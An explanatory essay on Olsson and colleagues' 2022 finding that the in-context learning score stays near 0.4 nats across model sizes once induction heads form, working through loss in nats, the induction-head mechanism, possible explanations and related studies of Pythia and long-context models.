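# Whether the amount of in-context learning stays constant across model sizes once induction heads form

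## The in-context learning score and induction heads

The in-context learning score measures how much better a language model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model has ten times as much text to go on by the 500th token, so the difference roughly indicates how much it benefits from what it has read, with no change to its weights (the numbers fixed by training). In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) computed the score for models built at the AI company Anthropic. Once the models had formed induction heads, components that continue a pattern which has already appeared in the text, a tiny two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters had nearly the same score, about 0.4. The researchers listed this result among their unexplained curiosities, since one would naively expect larger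 models to score higher.

### Loss, in nats

A language model takes the tokens so far and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To evaluate the model, researchers run it on real text and record the probability $p$ it gave to the token that actually came next at each position. The loss at that position is $-\ln p$, which is 0 when $p$ is 1, 0.69 when $p$ is 1/2, 2.30 when $p$ is 1/10 and 4.61 when $p$ is 1/100. Loss is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

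The loss on any single token is noisy, so researchers average over many texts. An average of logarithms is the logarithm of a geometric mean, and that gives the average loss a concrete reading. If $L_i$ is the average loss at position $i$ over $N$ texts, then

$$L_i = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln p_{n,i} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad e^{-L_i} = \Big(\prod_{n=1}^{N} p_{n,i}\Big)^{1/N}.$$

The right-hand side is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens, or its typical probability of being right. A fall in loss of $d$ nats multiplies this probability by $e^d$. A fall of 0.4 nats therefore multiplies it by about 1.49, and a fall of 0.15 nats, the most that the Anthropic models reached before they had induction heads, multiplies it by about 1.16. For example, if a model's loss falls from 3.0 to 2.6, its typical probability rises from 5.0% to 7.4%.

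The 49% increase in probability is an average, and individual tokens can gain more or less. The average loss also falls by 0.4 nats if nine tokens in ten stay exactly as hard to predict as before and the tenth becomes 55 times more likely (from 1.5% to 82%, say). Names and phrases that recur in a text produce uneven gains like this.

Loss falls over the course of a text because the model has more preceding text to predict from. At the first token it has only general frequencies. After a few dozen tokens it has evidence of the language and the kind of document, and later it also has names and phrases that the writer will use again. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured this decline across contexts of 1,024 tokens (the context is the text the model has in view). For a model of fixed size, loss followed a power law in position. Each doubling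 of the position reduced loss by roughly the same percentage, so loss fell quickly at first and more slowly later. They suggested that the cause might be correlations in language, which also fade with distance as a power law, or some more general feature of the architecture and its training, but they did not decide between the two.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

In-context learning is the improvement in a model's predictions that comes from the text it is given. Olsson and colleagues point out that researchers use the term for two different things.

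One sense is learning a task from examples in the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, used prompts containing worked examples of a task, such as English sentences with their French translations, followed by an unfinished example for the model to complete. This few-shot setting typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fitted into GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. The one-shot setting used a single example, and the zero-shot setting used only an instruction. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The rise of about seven points is in-context learning in this sense. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognizes one from its training.

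The other meaning of in-context learning is the falling loss that Kaplan and colleagues plotted. It is measured by comparing the loss at different positions in ordinary text, without a task or worked examples. Olsson and colleagues chose this meaning because it is more general and doesn't depend on anyone's selection of tasks, but they concede that it doesn't isolate any specific behavior. Demidov and Goswami (2024) similarly complain in *Induction*, a teaching page on the subject, that the score is hard to interpret in terms of concrete tasks.

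Loss on general text correlates on average with performance on tasks, but any one ability has very little effect on that loss. Olsson and colleagues note that the emergence of arithmetic, for instance, would be microscopic on a loss curve. A model can lower its loss over a page by learning that the heroine is named Catherine and still be unable to work out from five examples that it should translate. So an in-context learning score that stays constant across model sizes need not conflict with Brown and colleagues' finding that few-shot performance rose faster with size than zero-shot performance did.

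### The score and its sign

In symbols,

$$\text{in-context learning score} = L_{50} - L_{500}.$$

To compute the score, Olsson and colleagues ran every model on the same 10,000 random texts of 512 tokens each and averaged the loss at each position across texts. They say they picked positions 50 and 500 "somewhat arbitrarily". Position 500 is close to the end of the text. Position 50 is near the start, but late enough for the text to have established basics such as its language and document type. They intentionally left out the quick gains before that point.

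The paper is inconsistent about the score's sign. The formal definition subtracts the loss at position 50 from the loss at position 500, so the score is negative for a model that improves. The results table, the discussion of curiosities and the appendix use the same order, but the paper's first argument describes the score as the 50th token's loss minus the 500th's and gives positive values. A plot that follows the formal definition slopes downward as in-context learning gets better. The order in the formula above is more convenient because a higher number means a larger improvement.

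The score is a difference between two losses, so it does not depend on their overall level. A model whose loss falls from 4.0 to 3.6 nats and one whose loss falls from 2.5 to 2.1 both score 0.4, although the second is far better at every position. The score also excludes any advantage that a model has gained by position 50 and keeps afterward.

### How an induction head works

The models in question are transformers. A transformer holds a vector, a list of numbers, for each position in the text and updates these vectors layer by layer. Attention heads are the components that move information from earlier positions to later ones. Each head computes a query vector $q_i$ from the current position $i$, and a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$ from each position $j$ up to and including the current one. It turns the match between query and keys into weights that sum to one, and its output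 is the weighted average of the values (a further matrix then writes this back into the vector at position $i$):

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j\le i} \alpha_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j}}{\sum_{l\le i} e^{q_i\cdot k_l}}.$$

A head "attends" to a position when it gives that position a large weight.

Suppose a text contains a token A followed by a token B, and A later appears again, as in [A][B] … [A]. An induction head raises the probability that B comes next, but it needs a head in an earlier layer to do this. Olsson and colleagues use the opening of *Harry Potter* as an illustration, where A could be "Mrs" and B could be "D", the first piece of "Dursley".

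1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward. The vector at B now holds two facts: the token here is B, and the token before it was A.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its query at the second A from the current token. It computes its keys from the information that the previous-token head wrote, in other words from what came just before each position. Query and key match at B, so the head attends to B.
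3. The induction head copies B's identity into the vector at the second A. This raises B's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

The induction head works whatever A and B are, even if they never occurred together in training, because it applies a rule and doesn't need a stored table of which token tends to follow which. Olsson and colleagues also saw signs of another mechanism with the same result in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. In that mechanism, the earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and retrieves their positions, and the induction head shifts those positions forward by one. Both mechanisms require two heads, one after the other.

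That is why a standard one-layer model cannot build an induction head in this way. The key at B's position depends only on B itself and perhaps its place in the text. It contains no information about the A before it, so a head at the second A cannot single B out. One-layer models do have simpler copying heads, which raise the probability of tokens that appeared earlier without checking what preceded them.

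Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved a formal version of this in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. In their task, a model must output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank if there was none. They measure a transformer's size as $hmp$, the product of its number of heads, vector dimension and bits of precision. A one-layer model's size must grow at least in proportion to the text length $n$ to solve the task. A two-layer model can solve it with a fixed number of heads, a fixed dimension and about $\log n$ bits of precision.

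The proof uses a text made of $k$ pairs, each a marker followed by a bit, where exactly one marker is a question mark. Another question mark comes at the end, and the correct final output is the bit that followed the earlier one. Suppose Alice knows the bits and Bob knows which pair has the question mark. A head's output is a weighted average, which splits into a part that Alice can compute and a part that Bob can compute, and Alice's part doesn't depend on which pair has the question mark. She can therefore send Bob her part for every head in a message of roughly $hmp$ bits, and he can finish the calculation. But a message from which Bob can recover any one of $k$ arbitrary bits must be at least $k$ bits long, so $hmp$ must be at least roughly $k$, which is about half of $n$. The theorem is about exact solutions on all inputs, so a wide one-layer model could still handle short texts, or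 get some of the benefit on real ones.

### The test for induction heads

This circuit is hard to identify from the weights of a large model, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must show prefix matching, where it attends to the token that followed the pattern's last occurrence, and copying, where its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. Random tokens rule out the possibility that a plain copying head finds the right token just because that token is a plausible continuation, as could happen on ordinary text.

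The prefix matching score is the average share of attention a head gives to the tokens an induction head should attend to, in a sequence of 25 random tokens repeated four times. The most and least common tokens are left out. The copying score uses 25 random tokens and is the share of the head's total increase to the logits that goes to the attended token, on a scale from −1 to 1. Both scores are averaged over ten such sequences.

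The results form a continuum, although some heads stand out clearly from chance. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a head that repeats text literally scored 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying. Another head, which lines up English, French and German versions of a sentence, scored 0.85 and only 0.20. Heads like this translation head are the reason why Olsson and colleagues think induction could account for much more than verbatim repetition. They propose that the same heads also complete patterns whose parts are merely similar, [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* might be the French word for A. (Later work on few-shot tasks gives a large role to a different kind, function vector heads, whose output represents the task itself.)

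Outside Anthropic, Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, applied the behavioral definition of induction heads to the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and found candidates in both. In a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested how closely real heads in two-layer models follow the idealized mechanism. When he replaced the previous-token head's attention with perfect attention to the previous token, he recovered 99% of the loss difference that removing the head would cause. For the induction head, a simple rule that attends to exact [A][B] … [A] matches, and to the first token when there is no match, recovered about 65%. Also matching on the last two tokens recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

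### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (elsewhere they give 1 to 3 billion for their small models). The in-context learning score jumps in the same window, and they call this the phase change. It also appears in the overall training curve as a small bump where the loss briefly falls faster. Before the window, loss stops improving much after about token position 50, while afterward it keeps falling further into the text. This fits an earlier observation by Kaplan and colleagues that models learn short-range information first and longer-range correlations only later in training.

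On the *Harry Potter* passage, the model's predictions change mostly where tokens repeat. The model gets much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", a sequence that occurs several times. It gets worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

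## The 2022 observation and its authors' explanation

Olsson and colleagues found that the in-context learning score rises to about the same level during the phase change in every model with more than one layer, whatever its size. They studied 34 decoder-only (left-to-right) transformers in four series. They built two series of small models, with one to six layers, for the study. One has only attention heads, while the other also has MLPs, layers that process each position separately. A third series has an altered attention mechanism that lets even a single layer form induction heads. The comparison across sizes relies mainly on the fourth series, six "full-scale" models that Anthropic was also using for other projects.

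| Parameters (without embeddings) | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 million | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| 42 million | 6 | 12 | 72 |
| 200 million | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| 810 million | 16 | 32 | 512 |
| 2.7 billion | 24 | 48 | 1,152 |
| 13 billion | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |

These six belong to a family that Anthropic described in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). The family also includes a 52-billion-parameter model. Every model in the family, whatever its size, trained on 400 billion tokens. The small models trained on about 10 billion tokens, from an earlier version of roughly the same mix of web pages, books and code.

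Each model comes from a single training run, and models that share a dataset saw the same examples in the same order. The small models have 200 saved copies (snapshots), taken about every 50 million tokens. The full-scale models have 14 or 15, mostly saved each time the number of training steps doubled. A window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens therefore contains about 50 snapshots of a small model but only one of a typical full-scale model, at about 4.3 billion tokens.

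### A flat score

The score rises from below 0.15 nats to about 0.4 during the phase change and stays there for the rest of training. One-layer models, which have no induction heads, never predict much better at position 500 than at position 50. Olsson and colleagues report that over 75% of the final score forms during the phase change, which implies that the score before it was usually 0.1 or less.

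The models kept improving after the phase change, even though their score stayed at 0.4. Their loss at position 50 continued to fall, and the score could stay constant only if their loss at position 500 fell by about the same amount.

It is hard to tell exactly how close the scores are, because the paper gives only a curve for each model and one rounded figure, and describes the scores as "more or less the same". Averaging over 10,000 texts also leaves some noise. If the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of 3 nats, say, then the average at one position has a standard error of 0.03 nats, and the difference between two positions has a standard error of about 0.04. But every model was tested on the same texts, and a token that is hard for one model is usually hard for the others, so much of this noise cancels when comparing models. A large difference between sizes would probably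 have been noticed, but a difference of a few hundredths of a nat could have been missed.

### Parallel loss curves

Equal scores have a simple consequence for the gap between a small model $S$ and a large model $B$. Rearranging the terms gives

$$L^{S}_{50}-L^{S}_{500}=L^{B}_{50}-L^{B}_{500}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad L^{S}_{50}-L^{B}_{50}=L^{S}_{500}-L^{B}_{500}.$$

The second equation means that the large model's lead over the small model is the same at position 500 as at position 50. A lead of 1.2 nats means that the large model's typical probability for the correct token is 3.3 times the small model's at both positions.

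Equal leads at two positions don't prove that the curves run parallel in between, since the large model could pull ahead at position 200 and then fall back. They also leave open whether 50 and 500 happen to be lucky choices. Olsson and colleagues therefore recomputed the score for the full-scale models with the final position of the context, 8,192, as the endpoint and a range of other positions as the starting point. The results varied only slightly between models. This covers other pairs of positions too, because

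$$L_i-L_j=(L_i-L_{8192})-(L_j-L_{8192}),$$

and if both terms on the right are about the same for all models, so is the left side.

The one small departure from this pattern was in the unexpected direction: around position 100, small models lower their loss very slightly more per token than large ones, so they catch up a little in the middle of the text. Olsson and colleagues think the small models are picking up easy gains that the large models had already made near the beginning.

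If the larger models' lead doesn't grow after position 50, it must form earlier, and most of it forms within the first ten tokens. Neel Nanda, one of the paper's co-authors, gave rough figures in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP. The 13-billion-parameter model leads the 13-million-parameter model by about 1 nat at position 10 and about 1.2 nats at position 100. By position 8,000, the lead has shrunk very slightly.

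Nanda's numbers are approximate, but they limit the claim that the choice of positions doesn't matter, because the score is constant across model sizes only if it leaves out the beginning of the text. The largest model's lead grows by about 0.2 nats between positions 10 and 100, so a score that ran from position 10 to position 500 would favor it by about 0.2 nats, half the size of the standard score. A score that started at the first token would favor it by much more, because even a small model can learn the general token frequencies used to predict that token.

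Using the first ten tokens of a text counts as in-context learning under the paper's broad definition, and large models get more out of those tokens. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because large models know more about the world and so need less information from the text. But knowledge also makes a short text more informative. For example, the words "The capital of Peru is" help a model much more if it knows the answer. The loss curves alone don't show how much of the advantage comes from prior knowledge and how much from better use of the ten tokens.

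### The "harder bits" explanation

Olsson and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the constant score. Large models already have a lower loss at position 50, so lowering it by a further 0.4 nats is probably harder. A large model would then be doing more difficult in-context learning than a small one with the same score. They write that this makes the result "strange" rather than "shocking".

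They support this with an analogy to training. At first, a model can reduce its loss a lot by just memorizing which token tends to follow which. Once it has used up these easy gains, it has to learn more sophisticated algorithms, such as induction heads, which are harder to learn and reduce the loss by less. The last fractions of a bit might require human-level understanding of language. This describes training reasonably well, but Olsson and colleagues did not measure how difficult the gains between positions 50 and 500 are for models of different sizes.

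Whether a lower starting loss makes these gains harder depends on how much of the text's information the model already has from general knowledge. For example, at some point in a text about France that repeatedly mentions Paris, a small model might give "Paris" a probability of 5% from general knowledge alone and a large model 20%, while both would give it 80% after seeing the earlier mentions. The small model then gains $\ln(0.80/0.05)=2.8$ nats from the text and the large one only $\ln(0.80/0.20)=1.4$, because the large model's general knowledge already supplied more of the same information.

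Now suppose the recurring word is a surname the writer made up. Neither model can guess it in advance, so both might start at 0.1% and reach 80% after seeing it. Both would then gain 6.7 nats. Greater knowledge of the world does not make this gain smaller or harder to get.

If most of the 0.4 nats is like the "Paris" example, large models lose some of the gain that small models get from the text and must make up for it with more advanced uses of context. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they don't know why the two effects would balance so exactly. The balance would have to hold over a thousandfold range of model sizes and throughout training after the phase change. It is hard to believe that it would persist by coincidence, and they don't identify a mechanism that would maintain it.

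A simpler possibility, in the same footnote, is that the two sources of information may not overlap much. Most of the gain after position 50 would then be like the gain on the made-up surname, available to any model with induction heads, and no opposing effects would need to balance.

This idea seems more promising, but it can only be approximately right, because there are signs of some overlap. Small models catch up slightly around position 100, and in small attention-only models, disabling most heads other than induction heads raised the score. Olsson and colleagues interpret this to mean that some tokens can be predicted either with or without the earlier text, so a model that has lost the ability to predict them without it gains more from having it.

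In the AXRP interview, Nanda suggested another reason why large models might not score higher. They have many long-range skills that a tiny model could not have, but these may be too specialized to affect the average loss. For example, a skill that makes one token in a thousand 20 times more likely lowers the average by 0.003 nats, less than a hundredth of the score. This fits well with the idea of little overlap. All the models would share a large gain from recurring names and phrases, and the extra abilities of the large ones would add little to the score.

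Breaking down the 0.4 nats by token type at each model size would help decide between these explanations. The paper's evidence on this is mainly the *Harry Potter* passage, which its authors describe as anecdotal. Nanda answered "Not really. It's weird" when the interviewer asked whether the constant score had become any clearer since publication.

### One score, possibly several mechanisms

The constant score does not show that induction heads do the same job in the 13-billion-parameter model as in the two-layer one, because the score combines gains of every kind. For example, a two-layer model could score 0.4 nats by gaining 0.35 from verbatim repetition and 0.05 from other sources, while a large model could get the same score by gaining 0.2 from repetition and 0.2 from following the argument of the text.

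Olsson and colleagues make a similar point about training. The loss at position 50 keeps falling, so a model may need additional mechanisms to continue achieving the same drop from a lower starting point. They therefore think the case that induction heads account for most in-context learning is stronger at the phase change than at the end of training.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also describes an alternative in which induction heads are only part of what forms during the phase change. Models may be learning composition in general, where one head uses an earlier head's output, and induction heads may be just the kind of composition that researchers know how to recognize. The two-layer model has 24 heads and the largest model has 1,600, so the largest has room for many combinations that a small model doesn't. Above some size, these could contribute more to the score than induction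 heads do.

Against this, Olsson and colleagues argue from continuity. Models of all sizes go through the phase change, form induction heads and show about the same scores before and after. If the mechanism changes somewhere between small and large models, they ask, why is there no visible sign of it in any of their measurements? This is the last of the paper's six arguments, and Nanda told AXRP that it was "kind of cheating", because it mostly extends the other five from small models to large ones. (Nanda still thinks that it is correct.)

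The argument has some force, since a single mechanism is the simplest explanation for so many similarities. But the constant score adds little support, because the score could stay the same even if the mechanism changed. Some of the paper's other measurements change with size. Induction heads form in the last layer of the small attention-only models, whereas in the two largest models most of them are in the first half of the layers. The full-scale models with more than 16 layers also have a few heads that attend to the same token as an induction head would, but lower its probability. These findings suggest that the large models aren't simply enlarged copies of the small ones, though neither shows that large models learn from context in a different way.

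Disabling heads in the large models would be a more direct test. Olsson and colleagues disabled heads only in small models, because the compute needed to test every head grows faster than model size.

### Limits of the design

The study has only one training run per model, so it can't show how much the score would vary between two models of the same size. If repeated runs differed by 0.05 nats, for instance, neither a trend of that size across the six models nor the lack of one would mean much.

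The shared data order is more of a problem for the timing of the phase change than for the final score. Models that see the same examples in the same order might change at the same moment because of something in the data. Olsson and colleagues partly addressed this by training another set of small models only on books, and the phase change developed in the same way. They did not repeat the check with full-scale models. The snapshots of those models are also too sparse to show the exact timing or shape of the jump, but this matters less for the score afterward, which was confirmed at several later snapshots.

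The comparison between the two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter one is confounded by a roughly 40-fold difference in the amount of training and by different versions of the dataset. The six full-scale models make a cleaner comparison, but their depth, width and number of heads all change with size. They also come from one company and share a vocabulary, a context length and a broad mix of training text. The study doesn't show whether 0.4 nats, or a constant score at all, would appear with other data or a different design.

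The replications by Scherlis and Lieberum don't settle this, because both looked at induction heads and neither reported how the in-context learning score varies with model size. Scherlis had only two-layer models, and Lieberum did not report how the public models' loss changed between early and late positions.

Nanda later invited others to replicate the phase change in public models, in a list of open problems called *200 COP in MI Analysing Training Dynamics*. The list does not include the constant score, but Nanda recommends Pythia there as a resource. Pythia is a series of public models from the research group EleutherAI that range from 19 million to 13 billion parameters, almost the same range as Anthropic's full-scale models. The Pythia models all trained on the same data in the same order, and each has 143 evenly spaced snapshots, about ten times as many as Anthropic's.

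## Comparisons across model sizes in other model families

Computing the in-context learning score for each of the Pythia models would be a simple way to directly replicate the finding that the score stays constant, but none of the following studies did this. Some plotted loss at every position, which comes close, and others measured particular uses of context, such as repeating a list or copying a stray word.

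A replication would also need more than one training run per size. Kaplan and colleagues found that the final loss of a 3-million-parameter model varied by about 0.05 nats between runs, and that bigger models varied about as much. Much of this variation, though probably not all, affects the loss at positions 50 and 500 equally and so cancels out of the in-context learning score.

### Loss by position

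The power law that Kaplan and colleagues found applies to each model separately. They also compared models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell steadily with size at every token position except the first. Larger models improved more quickly over the early tokens, which suggested to them that larger models need less text to detect a pattern.

A steeper curve is compatible with a constant score. If loss follows a pure power law, $L_T = A\,T^{-a}$ at position $T$, then

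$$L_{50}-L_{500} = L_{50}\,(1-10^{-a}),$$

so the drop is a fixed percentage of the loss at position 50. A drop of 0.4 nats is 10% of a loss of 4.0 but 14% of a loss of 2.8. The exponent $a$ would have to be about 0.046 for the first model and 0.067 for the second. In other words, a large model has to improve faster in percentage terms just to match a small one in nats.

Part of the large models' lead on the earliest tokens, however, may come from spare capacity rather than special skill at using a few words. Kaplan and colleagues also trained some models on contexts of only eight tokens, and even modestly sized ones beat the largest 1,024-token models on the very earliest tokens. Those eight positions make up less than 1% of a 1,024-token context, so a model trained on long texts gains little overall by getting better at them.

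*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) compares language with other kinds of data. In language, the loss falls with position in the context as a power law plus a constant, and video shows the same pattern when the loss is averaged over each frame. Images don't follow this pattern. When a model predicts an image pixel by pixel, the loss is highest for the first pixels and near the center of the picture, presumably because the main subject is there. The benefit of more context therefore depends on how the data is arranged, whereas the improvement with model size took much the same form in every domain tested. This makes it unlikely that 0.4 nats is a constant of all transformers. A different mix of text could give a different number, even if that number were still the same across model sizes.

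The constant in "power law plus a constant" is a floor that the loss approaches as the text gets longer. An example with invented numbers shows how two models with different floors can have nearly the same score. Let

$$L_T = c + A\,T^{-a},$$

with $c=3.4$, $A=4$ and $a=0.5$ for a small model, and $c=2.3$, $A=5$ and $a=0.6$ for a large one. The table gives their losses in nats (I computed the leads before rounding).

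| Position | Small model | Large model | Large model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.40 | 7.30 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 4.66 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 3.97 | 2.78 | 1.19 |
| 500 | 3.58 | 2.42 | 1.16 |
| 8,192 | 3.44 | 2.32 | 1.12 |

The small model scores 0.39 and the large one 0.36, a difference that could easily have gone unnoticed in the Anthropic study. Nearly all of the lead appears within ten tokens. It peaks around position 58 and then shrinks slightly, much as Nanda described for the real models.

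The floor $c$ drops out of the score, which depends only on $A$ and $a$:

$$L_{50}-L_{500} = A\cdot 50^{-a}\,(1-10^{-a}).$$

The large model's total gain from context is larger, but its curve is steeper, so more of that gain has occurred by position 50. With an exponent of 0.5 instead of 0.6, the large model would have scored 0.48, so the formula doesn't force the scores to agree. A constant score is compatible with faster early learning, but the formula doesn't explain why real models would have values of $A$ and $a$ that offset each other.

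Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Scaling Law for Large Language Models*, fitted a slightly different curve to models with 9.8 million to 6.7 billion parameters, which they trained on the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources. Their formula for the loss at position $i$ is

$$L_i = \frac{a_0}{1+a_1(i-1)} + a_2.$$

Here $a_2$ is the floor, $a_0$ is roughly the difference between the first token's loss and the last token's, and $a_1$ sets how quickly the loss falls. They saved a snapshot every billion tokens, and the formula fitted over 99% of the snapshots well ($R^2$ above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit). In these terms,

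$$L_{50}-L_{500} = a_0\left(\frac{1}{1+49a_1}-\frac{1}{1+499a_1}\right).$$

For instance, the invented values $a_0=5$ and $a_1=0.2$ give a score of 0.41, whatever the floor is.

Xiong and colleagues mainly studied how the parameters change during training. Both $a_0$ and $a_1$ level off partway through a run of 400 billion tokens, after which only $a_2$ keeps falling. The loss then falls by the same amount at every position, so the score stays constant. They checked this against the measured losses of the 468-million and 1.2-billion-parameter models, which improved roughly evenly across positions after about 100 billion tokens.

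This independently supports one part of the 2022 result, that the score stays flat while a model continues to improve. It doesn't establish that the score is the same across model sizes, which would also require $a_0$ and $a_1$ to give the same score for each model. The timing also differs. Between 20 and 40 billion tokens, loss was still falling less at the start of the text than further on, whereas the Anthropic scores had leveled off by about 5 billion. The two findings could be consistent if the smaller drop in loss was mostly before position 50, but the fitted law alone isn't enough to determine that.

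### What an ideal predictor would gain

A model's loss has two parts: the loss that even a perfect predictor would have with the same context, and the model's excess over it. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, use this standard decomposition to study context length. If $R_i$ is the perfect predictor's loss at position $i$ and $E_i$ is the model's excess, then

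$$L_{50}-L_{500} = (R_{50}-R_{500}) - (E_{500}-E_{50}).$$

The first bracket depends only on the text, so it is the same for every model. A constant score therefore means the excess changes by the same amount from position 50 to position 500 in small and large models.

Shi and colleagues argue that the excess should grow with context, because the perfect predictor becomes more complicated and harder for a model of fixed size to approximate. This effect should be smaller in a stronger model. The argument is a more formal version of the naive expectation that large models would have higher scores.

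If a model's excess loss over a perfect predictor never shrinks as the context grows, 0.4 nats is also a lower bound on how much a perfect predictor gains from the added context. That gain may be only slightly larger on average, in which case even a two-layer model with induction heads achieves nearly all of it. Or it may be much larger, in which case the 13-billion-parameter model falls as far short of it as the two-layer model does. The first possibility would explain the constant score more easily.

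But the excess can shrink, as it does for the small model in the earlier "Paris" example, because missing knowledge matters most when there is little context to replace it. This effect opposes the one Shi and colleagues describe, so their argument doesn't show which model size should have the higher score.

Their measurements don't settle the question either. They found that $C_0 + C/l^{\gamma}$, again a power law plus a constant, describes loss well as a function of context length $l$. But the models in their main comparison of loss and context length all have 8 or 9 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how the relationship varies with model size.

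### Gains from longer contexts

Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, kept the target token fixed and varied how much preceding text the model could see, from 1 to 1,023 tokens. This controls for the possibility that tokens late in a text might be easier to predict for reasons other than having more context. They tested two sizes of GPT-2 (117 million and 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6.1 billion).

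Most of the improvement came from contexts of 8 to 256 tokens. Each extra token of context was also scored by how much it changed a prediction, and the scores were scaled to add up to the same total for every model. Distant tokens had a smaller share in the larger models, perhaps because those models can do more with the nearby text. A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gain in nats. The test set was also small, with only eight documents and about 20,000 tokens. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that larger models rely more on distant text.

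Their breakdown by part of speech is more useful for explaining the score. For most kinds of words, GPT-J's loss leveled off after 16 to 64 tokens of context. Proper nouns were the exception. They were the hardest words to predict from a short context, but their loss fell below that of common nouns at 162 tokens and kept falling after that. This is what one would expect if much of the gain after position 50 comes from names that have already appeared in the text.

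The same breakdown for each model size could help explain why the sizes agree. The breakdowns may differ, since names in the context were less informative for the smallest GPT-2 than for the other two models. Cífka and Liutkus suggest that larger models may recognize more names from training or be better at copying them over a distance.

Studies of much longer contexts mostly measure accuracy on tasks, and their results are mixed:

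- Shi and colleagues tested Qwen3 chat models on RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tasks. On a task that involves finding the most common words in a long list, accuracy first rose and then fell as they revealed more of the input. The peak came later for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion one. This is the clearest sign that larger models benefit from more context, but it concerns a single task.
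- *RepoReasoner* (2026) compared 10,000 with 30,000 tokens of context on predicting the output of code. GPT-4.1 Mini and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 improved slightly. A general 14-billion-parameter Qwen model improved more, from 36.0% to 40.3%, while a version specialized for code fell from 40.4% to 37.8%.
- *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) tested models on finding a passkey in texts far longer than the 512 tokens they had trained on. A 120-million-parameter model kept its accuracy above 80% at 512 times that length, and larger models failed much sooner. After a brief round of training on 1,024-token texts, the largest model, with 1.1 billion parameters, improved the most.

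These results don't contradict the constant score. Extra context in the RULER and code tests can contain distractions as well as evidence, and the passkey test measures how well a model handles unfamiliar lengths. A model could become much better at all three tests without changing its average loss at position 500 of an ordinary text.

### Repeating a list

Verbatim repetition is the behavior closest to the definition of an induction head. Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak (2024), in *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale*, tested it in eight Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. (Pythia's names count the embedding parameters that Anthropic's figures leave out, so the two smallest are smaller than any of Anthropic's full-scale models.)

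They used 230 versions of a short story in which Mary reads a list of three unrelated nouns, has a cup of coffee and reads the list again. Their measure is the percentage by which the loss on a noun falls the second time:

$$\text{repeat loss change} = 1-\frac{\text{loss on the repeated noun}}{\text{loss on its first appearance}}.$$

All the models larger than 31 million parameters reached nearly 100%, and the two smallest reached about 80%. When the second list contained different nouns, the change stayed below 10%, so the models were responding to the repetition rather than just to having more text.

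A model that reduces the loss on a noun by 80% predicts it much less reliably than one that reduces it by nearly 100%. If the loss starts at 10 nats, an 80% reduction leaves 2 nats, which means the model gives the noun a probability of 14%. A 98% reduction leaves 0.2 nats, or a probability of 82%. The difference is 1.8 nats on that noun, but if only one token in a hundred were like this, the average loss would differ by 0.018 nats. A real weakness in the smallest models might therefore have little effect on the in-context learning score.

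Above 31 million parameters, the result is consistent with models of very different sizes sharing the same large gain from repeated words. It can't show that their ability is equal, because the measure stops at 100% and can't capture any differences beyond that. The 70-million-parameter model's results varied more from noun to noun than those of the larger models. It reduced its loss by 62% on the first noun of the repeated list and by 95% on the last.

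An induction head can easily predict the later nouns in the repeated list, because the previous noun has just recurred. A model probably has to rely more on the words saying that Mary read the list again to predict the first noun, and larger models seem to be better at using those words.

The learning curves also resemble the phase change. Retrieval began to improve after about 1 billion training tokens and leveled off at about 4 billion in the larger models and about 20 billion in the two smallest.

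### Harder in-context tasks

Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, gave Pythia models of various sizes, at various stages of training, six tasks to learn from the prompt. Four use random tokens, so the models can't have memorized the answers:

- continuing a sequence that appeared earlier;
- doing so when the sequence has a gap filled with different tokens each time;
- labeling a sequence according to which token it contains;
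- picking out the token at a particular place in a sequence.

The other two draw on knowledge from training. One is translating common words, and the other is working out a country's capital after the prompt has swapped it with another country's.

The models could follow patterns made of random tokens, but they did worse when the tokens were rare. Niu and colleagues take this as evidence that in-context learning is not a symbolic algorithm that works equally well on any input. It also complicates the simplest explanation of the constant score, which is that every model with induction heads benefits fully when an unfamiliar name recurs. This may not matter much in practice, since a tokenizer usually splits an unfamiliar name into common pieces.

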